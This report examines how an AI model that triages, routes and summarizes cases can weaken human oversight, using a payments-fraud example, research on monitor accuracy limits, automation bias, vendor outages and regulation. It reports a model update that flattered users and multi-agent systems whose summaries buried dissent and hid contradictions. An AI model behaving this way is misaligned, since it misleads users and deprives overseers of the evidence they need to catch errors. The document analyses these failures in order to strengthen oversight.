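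Using a different model from the same family as the reviewer reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four model families, none of which rated its own answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the others, and adjusting for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found the text reduced it by 61 percent, which fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation that judges favor text they find more predictable. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that judges were also modestly more lenient toward unacceptable answers from their own family.

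*Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that rated models trained on AI-written text. The bias averaged 23.6 percent when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9 percent when a model from the same series had, and 2.8 percent when a model from a different series of the same family had.

A proposed payment consists mostly of names, amounts and account numbers, so the model's preference for familiar wording should matter less to the payments company than the gaps in the model's knowledge. Starting a fresh conversation also gives the model no new evidence unless the company provides some, such as the supplier register.

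## What human overseers lose when one system triages, routes and summarizes

A human reviewer does not share the model's training or its earlier reasoning, so they could catch mistakes that the model would repeat when reviewing its own work. To do so, the reviewer must receive the case, have the authority to stop it and see the evidence against it. At the payments company, all three depend on the mediating model.

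### Misses do not appear in the queue

Analysts complain about false alarms, but a miss may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks why its bill is unpaid. Managers who tune the model on analysts' complaints will reduce false alarms, and the queue will look better even if misses increase.

The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of what the model discarded. Lawyers have done this with software that sorts documents for lawsuits. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), they used samples to estimate "elusion", the proportion of relevant documents in the pile that nobody had reviewed. If a share q of the discards is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of the bad ones is

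(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a company's discards were bad, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9 percent chance of containing no bad ones. A company that checks 300 random discards and finds no problem can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of its discards are bad. For other sample sizes, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of discards checked.

One percent of 10,000 discards would be 100 bad payments, but this company has only 20 a day. Even if the model cleared all 20, a sample of 300 discards would contain none of them on 55 percent of days. Checking 300 payments a day at two minutes each takes ten hours. If the company did this for 30 days and found no bad payments, it could put the upper limit at about 3.3 misses a day, still a sixth of all its bad payments.

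Lawyers have had the same problem. Samples of 2,399 documents became popular because they estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points, but two points is ten times the share of bad payments in this company. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of how many of the relevant documents a review found. Such a sample can reveal a major failure, but it can't guarantee that the review succeeded.

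The company will learn more per check if it samples where misses are likely. Suppose the model dismisses 200 alerts about new bank accounts each day, four of them wrongly. People who recheck 50 of these alerts will find at least one of the four on 69 percent of days. If they drew the 50 from all 10,000 discards instead, they would find one on 2 percent of days. Some random checks of all discards are still necessary, because a bad payment that never raised an alert will not be among the 200. US bank examiners also test transactions below the alert threshold. According to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019), regulators have taken action against institutions that let staffing levels drive the results of such tests.

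The people who check the sample need the original records. If they recognize only half of the bad payments they see, finding none in a sample of 300 limits the bad share to 2 percent instead of 1. If they read only the model's summaries, they may recognize almost none, and finding no bad payments is then very weak evidence that few exist.

### The wrong label and the wrong reader

The clerk who received the forged invoice may have had no access to fraud records, no power to freeze a supplier's account and only a few seconds to check each payment.

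Suppose the fraud team stops 90 percent of the bad payments it receives and the clerks stop 20 percent. If the model sends 15 of the day's 20 bad payments to the fraud team and five to the clerks, an average of 5.5 go out. A perfect fraud team would stop another 1.5 a day. Sending the other five payments to the fraud team at its current 90 percent rate would stop another 3.5.

One way to route cases is to let the model decide those it is sure of and send people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of paid online raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters did better, at 71.3 percent against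 60.5 percent. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The AI made about 236 errors, but only about 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people. The rest, more than half, were in sentences it was confident about, so no rater saw them under this arrangement. The forged invoice is the same kind of error, since the model was confident about a familiar supplier.

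*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a smaller test in which three AI systems handled 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. Two standard agent designs made five and six wrong decisions without triggering a human review of any of them. Seck's own system sent its errors to a person before acting on them. Because the test had only 11 cases and Seck was evaluating his own design, the results illustrate the risk of unreviewed errors but don't reliably measure it.

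A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening showed that routing by AI can work well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI model scored half the women's mammograms on a scale of 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

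*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) followed the trial's 105,934 women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out a rate more than 20 percent worse with AI, which was its aim. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and false positives did not increase.

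This differs from the payments company in two ways. A woman with a low score lost the second reader, but a qualified radiologist still looked at her mammogram, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. A missed cancer is also usually diagnosed later, so the researchers could count misses in both groups, whereas a company may never discover that it paid a bill twice. The scores alone would have been a poor guide to the missed cancers. When researchers ran two versions of a screening model on past mammograms, both gave the top score to only about 45 percent of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings.

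### What a reader cannot recover

Information theory sets a limit on what anyone can learn from a summary, called the data-processing inequality. In plain words, rewriting a record cannot add information about the case, and whatever the rewriting drops is gone for a reader who has nothing else. Let X be the truth about a payment, Y the full record and Z a summary that someone makes from Y alone. Then

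I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything in the record that bears on X. A summary can therefore be very short and do no harm if it includes the changed account number.

Suppose an AI system summarizes a forged invoice as "known supplier, usual amount, invoice attached." A genuine invoice from the same supplier would produce the same summary, so a clerk who sees only the summary has to treat the two payments alike. So would a more careful clerk or a second AI model, whether the missing details were left out by accident or on purpose. To tell the payments apart, the reader has to open another record.

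Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts a number on this limit for a monitor that judges from a single record. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases the monitor blocks and the share of good cases it approves. Guessing scores 50 percent. No monitor, human or machine, can score higher than

½ + ½TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of good cases differ from those of bad cases. It is the largest difference between how often good cases and bad cases produce a given kind of record. TV is 0 if good and bad cases produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

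Suppose the model's summaries mention a changed account number for 60 percent of bad payments and 10 percent of good ones, and differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.5, and the best possible score is 75 percent. A clerk reaches it by blocking every payment whose summary mentions a change, which stops 60 percent of the bad payments and lets through 90 percent of the good ones. More training for the clerk cannot raise the score, but summaries that mentioned every changed account number could.

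### Checks that models fail to make

Xu also tested how close AI monitors come to this limit. Each monitor read an exchange in which a customer of a shared AI service asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gave one. The monitor had to decide whether the detail belonged to a different customer. In the hardest version, the right and wrong details were drawn at random from the same list, so TV was 0 and no method could beat 50 percent. In the easiest version, the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as the blood group O+ given as a delivery address, so TV was 1. A 20-line program that checked each detail against a list scored 100 percent on this version.

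Nine language models averaged 60.9 percent on the easy version, and the best scored 70 percent. They were capable of doing better. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the detail was of the right kind, the average of the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, closing 61 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The same instruction made no difference on the hard version, as the formula implies.

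For the hard version, a monitor needs something to compare the exchange with. One option is to rerun the request with only the other customer's data changed. If the answer changes, it depended on data that should not have affected it. Xu gave some monitors the result of a real second run, had others predict it, and compared the two groups.

| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
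|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true detail | 68.2% | 100% |

The monitors' imagined answers matched the real second run only 1.2 percent of the time, mostly because the models repeated the detail they had already seen. Random guesses from the list would have matched 25 percent of the time. When Xu allowed the models to answer that they could not verify a case, they gave that answer in only 12.6 percent of the cases that were impossible to decide.

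In the payments company, the account number in the supplier register corresponds to the customer's true detail, and a phone call to the supplier corresponds to the second run. A model that reasons at length about what the supplier would probably say still has only one record to work from. The clerk also needs to be told to compare the account numbers. If clerks behave like Xu's models, the register could be much less useful without that instruction.

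A comparison also detects leaks only in the items it covers. Monitors that compared just the requested detail caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that flagged any difference caught 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere, but also wrongly flagged 75.7 percent of clean exchanges.

Xu used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and mostly artificial exchanges. Newer models may well notice a blood group in an address field without help, but they cannot overcome the limit on the hard version, because that limit does not depend on the monitor's ability.

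### How often AI summaries leave things out

The best measurements come from hospitals, where AI models summarize patients' records for doctors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries. Most comments were positive, and complaints about accuracy were more often about missing or confusing information than invented information.

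At a Dutch academic hospital, 20 AI-written discharge summaries, or 6.8 percent, scored two points or fewer out of five for completeness. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, ten of the 20 left out the course of the illness, nine left out the plan for managing it, and five left out the medication. If 6.8 percent of the payments company's summaries were that incomplete, the company would get 680 of them a day, although most would concern harmless payments.

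Omissions do not always matter, and people make them too. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to omit relevant facts when summarizing 100 cases, but the average error had little potential for harm. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians compared summaries of simulated records and rated the AI's version higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not omitted important information. A mediating system can still be a risk even if its summaries are no worse than human ones, because one model may leave out the same kind of fact every time, whereas 40 clerks would forget different things.

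### Agent teams that lose evidence on the way to agreement

Some systems summarize opinions as well as records. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied six such designs in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. In these designs, AI agents act as specialists, discuss a patient and combine their views into one answer. An AI auditor searched 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. In a test sample, medical experts rejected 48 of the auditor's 200 findings, so the failure rates based on its findings are approximate.

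In 5.11 percent of cases, an agent had the right answer but the final synthesis kept the majority's wrong one. In one, the agent playing the radiologist noticed enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but two others read them as normal and the synthesis used their reading. The rate was just under 4 percent in the first round of synthesis and 17 to 19 percent in later rounds. Cases that need several rounds are probably the most disputed, so the further discussion may not have caused the increase.

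In another 5.48 percent of cases, the synthesis ignored contradictions between the agents' arguments. In one case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging a cancer. The coordinating agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology, so a doctor reading that summary would have seen three specialists in agreement.

Evidence also changed as it passed between agents. Unsupported observations appeared in 16.63 percent of cases, and later agents often built on them without checking the source. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted the mistaken observation, and the team unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42 percent of cases instead of checking the evidence again.

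At the payments company, the system may likewise guess during triage that a payment is "low risk" and later present that guess to the clerk as fact. The clerk needs to see the source of each statement and any objection that was overruled at an earlier step.

### When reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attribute both this bias and complacency about machines to how people divide their attention. A clerk with hundreds of payments to approve has good reason to look hardest at the ones that seem doubtful, and a reassuring summary makes a payment seem less doubtful.

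Expertise reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on human judgment but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

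Training does not prevent overreliance on AI either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3 percent for this group and 84.9 percent for the other, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares flawed advice with sound advice, not with no advice.

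A warning can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 physicians, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both aids together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the gain.

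When people follow wrong AI advice, time pressure may make their mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice 38 times and corrected their own mistake 29 times. Under time pressure, they still abandoned correct judgments in about 7 percent of assessments, but their estimates were further from the truth.

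### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

What reviewers see strongly affects how they judge an AI system's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check an AI system's answers about science articles. About 70 percent of the answers were right. Each participant saw either the full article, three passages that a search program had picked from it, or an explanation by an AI model. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's average acceptance and accuracy.

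| Shown with the answer | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

People with the explanation were the fastest and felt just as sure of their judgments, but they missed most of the errors. The comparison is somewhat harsh on AI explanations, because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. But a mediating model that summarizes a payment it has already rated as low risk may justify that rating without being told to. The passages had a drawback too, since people who read them rejected about 16 percent of the right answers.

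Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern among their raters on sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing raters search results and quotations from websites raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3 percent.

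Evidence can also mislead when it seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A forged invoice is this kind of source, because it appears to support the payment.

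In the trials where AI help did little harm, reviewers usually had the original case and the AI was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the model erred in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its wrong advice led pathologists into a mistake in 12. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists received an AI-prepared account of each patient, then examined the patient themselves. Their notes showed no detectable sign of copying. Dratsch's radiologists also had the original images, but nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

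A person who sees the original case may still add nothing to the AI's judgment. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second. However, the physicians using AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone. Human sign-off may therefore add little accuracy even when the process works as intended.

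The best form of help can also change as people learn. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practiced raters, accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. A payments company that designed its approval screen for new clerks would have to test it again a few months later.

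## Outages, updates and the rules on dependence on one vendor

Even a clerk who has the right evidence on screen relies on a vendor to keep the mediating model running. Oversight can fail without any error of judgment if the model becomes unavailable or the vendor changes it. Either event can affect triage, routing and summarizing at once, and the company usually cannot choose when it happens.

### Four hours without the model

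On July 16, 2026, some requests to Claude failed for three hours and 45 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes a disruption a week later that lasted almost seven hours, with a partial recovery partway through.

Suppose the payments company's 10,000 daily payments arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, and its model is down for four hours. The agents propose 5,000 payments during the outage, ten of them bad. If the check fails open, all ten go out, compared with one in a normal half-day if the model misses 10 percent of bad payments. If it fails closed, 4,990 legitimate payments wait. Checking the payments by hand would take 42 clerks, the same number as for a full-day outage, because there would be half as many payments and half as much time to check them.

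The company can use different settings for different payments. Its fixed rule about new bank accounts works without the model. Suppose the rule flags 100 of the 5,000 payments, including six of the ten bad ones. The company can hold those 100 and release the rest. At two minutes each, one clerk could check the held payments in three hours and 20 minutes.

Which setting is cheapest depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of bad payments in a group, L the loss from paying a bad one, and c the cost of delaying a legitimate one. Holding the group costs less than releasing it if

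qL > (1 − q)c

The table assumes that a bad payment costs $10,000 and a delay costs $15 in late fees and phone calls.

| Setting | Bad payments sent | Legitimate payments delayed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 10 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 4,990 | $74,850 |
| Hold only payments to new accounts | 4 | 94 | $41,410 |

Holding flagged payments is cheaper as long as a delay costs less than about $638. For the other payments, the limit is about $8. If a delay costs between those two amounts, a single setting for all payments is wrong for one of the groups.

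The share of bad payments may also rise during an outage. Vendors announce outages on public status pages, and a fraudster who knows that the company fails open can wait for one. If the company fails closed instead, anyone who can knock out the check can stop it from paying its bills.

Some companies will have made this choice without noticing. The check fails open if a payment goes out unless the model flags it, because a model that is down flags nothing. It fails closed if the payment waits for the model's approval. A partial outage like the one in July is harder to handle because only some requests get an answer. The company's software then needs a rule for missing answers, and a programmer may have written it without asking the fraud team.

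### A security monitor that stopped the machines it guarded

A monitor's failure can also stop an organization's work without anyone having decided that it should. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it observe other programs closely, but a crash in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

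On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing new signs of attack. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file relied on a type of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the company's Falcon software supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch had done no harm. The new file was the first to require a particular value. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

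CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the fault had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. Macs and Linux machines kept running. Many of the affected machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand on each one. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

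Customers could choose to run a slightly older version of Falcon as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to its detection files. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and to give customers more control over when they received them.

An outage of a mediating AI model will not crash the customer's machines, because the model normally runs on the vendor's computers, but it will stop all payments if each one must wait for the model's approval. Protective software can also prolong an outage that began elsewhere. In the July disruption that OpenAI describes, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off traffic in one region. As services recovered, the provider's automated defenses against denial-of-service attacks caused a second wave of failures.

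### Three AI services down on one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time, so a second vendor, the obvious protection against an outage, may not always help. The table combines the providers' notices with press accounts of them, with times converted to UTC.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 (first notice) | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
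| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 (first fault fixed), 16:55 (incident closed) | A routing error |

The incident records confirm the overlap, but its length is less certain. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) puts it at 93 minutes, measured from the start of OpenAI's trouble to Claude's recovery. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's routing error lasted only 34 minutes. OpenAI's status page later recorded more errors, however, and Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's updates, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows the incident open until 16:55.

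The effect on a company would have depended on which products it used. By 15:25 all the Claude models except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI's notice named ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, so a backup monitor that used the API may have kept working. Duke University OIT's *AI* (2026) warned the university's users that morning about Claude, OpenAI and applications that rely on OpenAI's models.

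None of the providers has said that the outages were connected. A link between Anthropic's outage and Grok's is plausible, because Anthropic rents all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners". But SpaceXAI did not say which partners it meant or what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

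ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports another theory, popular on social media, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to OpenAI's services and overloaded them. OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, does not support this. Such a rush is still a reasonable worry for anyone planning a backup, because if thousands of companies name the same second vendor, an outage at the first could send them all there within minutes.

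Even a weak link between two vendors' outages matters. Suppose each vendor is unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. Claude and ChatGPT outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes in one morning. One unusual day is not enough to establish how closely outages are linked in general, but a company should not rely on an estimate made by multiplying the two vendors' failure rates.

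A contract with a second vendor also doesn't guarantee a working backup. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking that employees can finish the task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. The payments company could run the same exercise with no AI model, which might reveal that clerks who have read summaries for a year have no login for the supplier register.

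### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors cause some outages with their own updates. OpenAI traces one of its outages to a configuration change that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. Customers notice an outage, but an update that alters the model's judgment while leaving it running can go undetected for much longer.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Existing users received it automatically. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

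OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Results on the standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

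Many people noticed the change in GPT-4o because millions were talking to it directly, but a company that uses a model to sort payments sees mostly labels and short summaries. If an update made its model more agreeable, the model might more readily accept a note explaining why a supplier had changed banks. The review queue would get shorter, and managers might take that as an improvement. The update would affect triage, routing and summarizing on the same day, along with any backup that ran on the same model. A vendor or an intruder could also use an update to deliberately influence what overseers see.

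Many vendors let business customers stay on a specific dated version of a model. This gives customers time to test the next version, but it only delays the change, because vendors eventually retire old versions.

To test a new version, the company can run it on past payments whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the test includes 100 bad payments, the current model misses 10 of them, and the company raises an alarm if a new version misses 16 or more. If the new version's true miss rate is still 10 percent, chance alone will set off the alarm about 4 percent of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20 percent, the alarm will sound about 87 percent of the time. A rise from 10 to 13 percent would usually go unnoticed, although it would let through 0.6 more bad payments a day.

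### Which vendors the regulators supervise

Financial regulation has the most developed rules on dependence on outside technology, and financial firms are using more AI from outside suppliers in important work. In the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers' AI accounted for 53 percent of the systems that UK financial firms rated as highly important, up from 35 percent in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among all reported systems, the share was 39 percent. These figures do not show how many firms depend on the same supplier, so they do not measure the risk of a common-cause failure.

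The European Central Bank addressed that question in a paper of November 18, 2026. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), reliance on a few AI providers can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use the technology for different tasks. The same reasoning applies inside the payments company, where one model does three different jobs. The paper's recommendations include closer supervision of the most important providers and better statistics on how firms use AI.

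The EU can already oversee such providers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. The three European financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical based on how much the financial system relies on it, how important the activities it supports are, and how easily customers could replace it. A lead overseer can then demand information from the supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations.

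In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. Anthropic uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so European supervisors may already oversee some of the computers that run Claude without overseeing its developer.

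Outages involving suppliers are common enough to justify the attention. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers. Denis Beau of the French central bank told the Paris conference that 60 percent of serious incidents reported to supervisors in France are linked to outside providers, according to *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026). His figure includes indirect links, which probably explains part of the difference. It is less clear how much influence European supervisors have over American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

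The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the regime aims to manage risks to financial stability or confidence from a failure or disruption of a supplier's services. A parliamentary committee had demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury has since designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the specialist developers are not on this list either.

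Both regimes focus on whether a service keeps running and recovers quickly. A mediating model that stayed online all year would have perfect availability even if it missed twice as many bad payments as before.

### What the company itself has to do

Financial firms remain responsible for their own compliance even when regulators supervise their vendors. Under DORA, a firm must have continuity plans and backups, report major incidents, and prepare an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function. The exit strategy must account for a decline in the service's quality as well as its failure, so it could cover a harmful model update. Before signing a contract for such a function, the firm must also consider whether it could easily replace the vendor, and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives such as using different vendors.

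These duties would apply to the payments company only if it were a regulated financial firm. DORA would not cover a manufacturer that used the same AI system to pay its own suppliers.

The duties also assume that a firm understands what it has bought. In the UK survey, 24 percent of respondents said they had deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves. 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Reed and colleagues write that a user may not know about a risk because the supplier keeps the information confidential, because the supplier doesn't know either, or because the risk arises only when several companies' technologies interact. They would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match what the suppliers know and control. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would place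 more obligations on companies like Microsoft.

The EU's AI Act covers more industries than DORA, but its main requirements apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The Act also requires these systems to be robust and lets developers achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

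These requirements were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on August 2, 2026. The EU has since revised the timetable in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers. The European Commission's proposal set December 2, 2027, as the latest date for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

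The Act's rules for high-risk systems might never apply to the payments company. The list of high-risk uses includes judging the creditworthiness of individuals but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A model that sorts supplier invoices and writes summaries for clerks would probably not qualify as high-risk, even if its sorting determined in practice which payments anyone examined.

### A backup is not a second opinion

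These rules mostly require continuity measures such as backups, exit plans, tests and incident reports. None requires a company to use monitors that make different mistakes, or to measure how often its monitors miss the same case. A company could comply by keeping a second model on standby, but that model would check payments only while the first is down, so it would not catch anything the first one missed.

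A few provisions come closer. DORA requires central securities depositories, which keep the official records of who owns stocks and bonds, to have a second processing site far enough from the first to have "a distinct risk profile". This guards against common-cause failures such as floods and power cuts, but both sites can run identical software. When a high-risk system identifies a person remotely by face or other biometric data, the AI Act requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. The two people may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading photograph.

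Regulators have begun to study models that behave alike. Breeden's letter says the Bank of England is working on simulations of AI agents in financial markets, to learn when the agents might all trade in the same direction and how to prevent it. A group of experts from the public and private sectors, convened by the Bank and the FCA, is examining dependence on the same model providers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, made sound practices for the use of AI a priority for 2026. Its recommendations are not legally binding, though national regulators often adopt them.

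Industry has generally argued against further rules. Breeden reports that firms support the Bank's existing approach, which sets expectations for results without prescribing technologies. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe use of AI, although some worried about growing reliance on outside models. The trade association techUK argues that financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice.

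Ownership of the model is a poor test of whether an organization has a single point of failure. A bank that built its own model and used it for triage, routing and summarizing would not depend on an outside vendor, but one wrong judgment by the model could still defeat all three steps. The option to switch suppliers helps only if a firm uses it. A firm that sends every payment through one model misses the same problems whether or not it could switch.

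A rule requiring two suppliers would help with outages but could do little about shared mistakes. The two judges in Kohli's panel whose errors were most alike came from different companies. A regulator that wanted monitors to make different errors would have to ask for evidence, such as the number of known bad payments that both monitors missed. Firms could reasonably object that they learn about many bad payments months later or never, and that a small firm may have too few for the count to be useful.

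## How control of the mediating system becomes control of oversight

A party that controls the mediating system can deliberately harm oversight in ways similar to an outage or a faulty update, and can choose which cases are affected. This is called capture, a term from research on government regulators.

### From regulators to overseers

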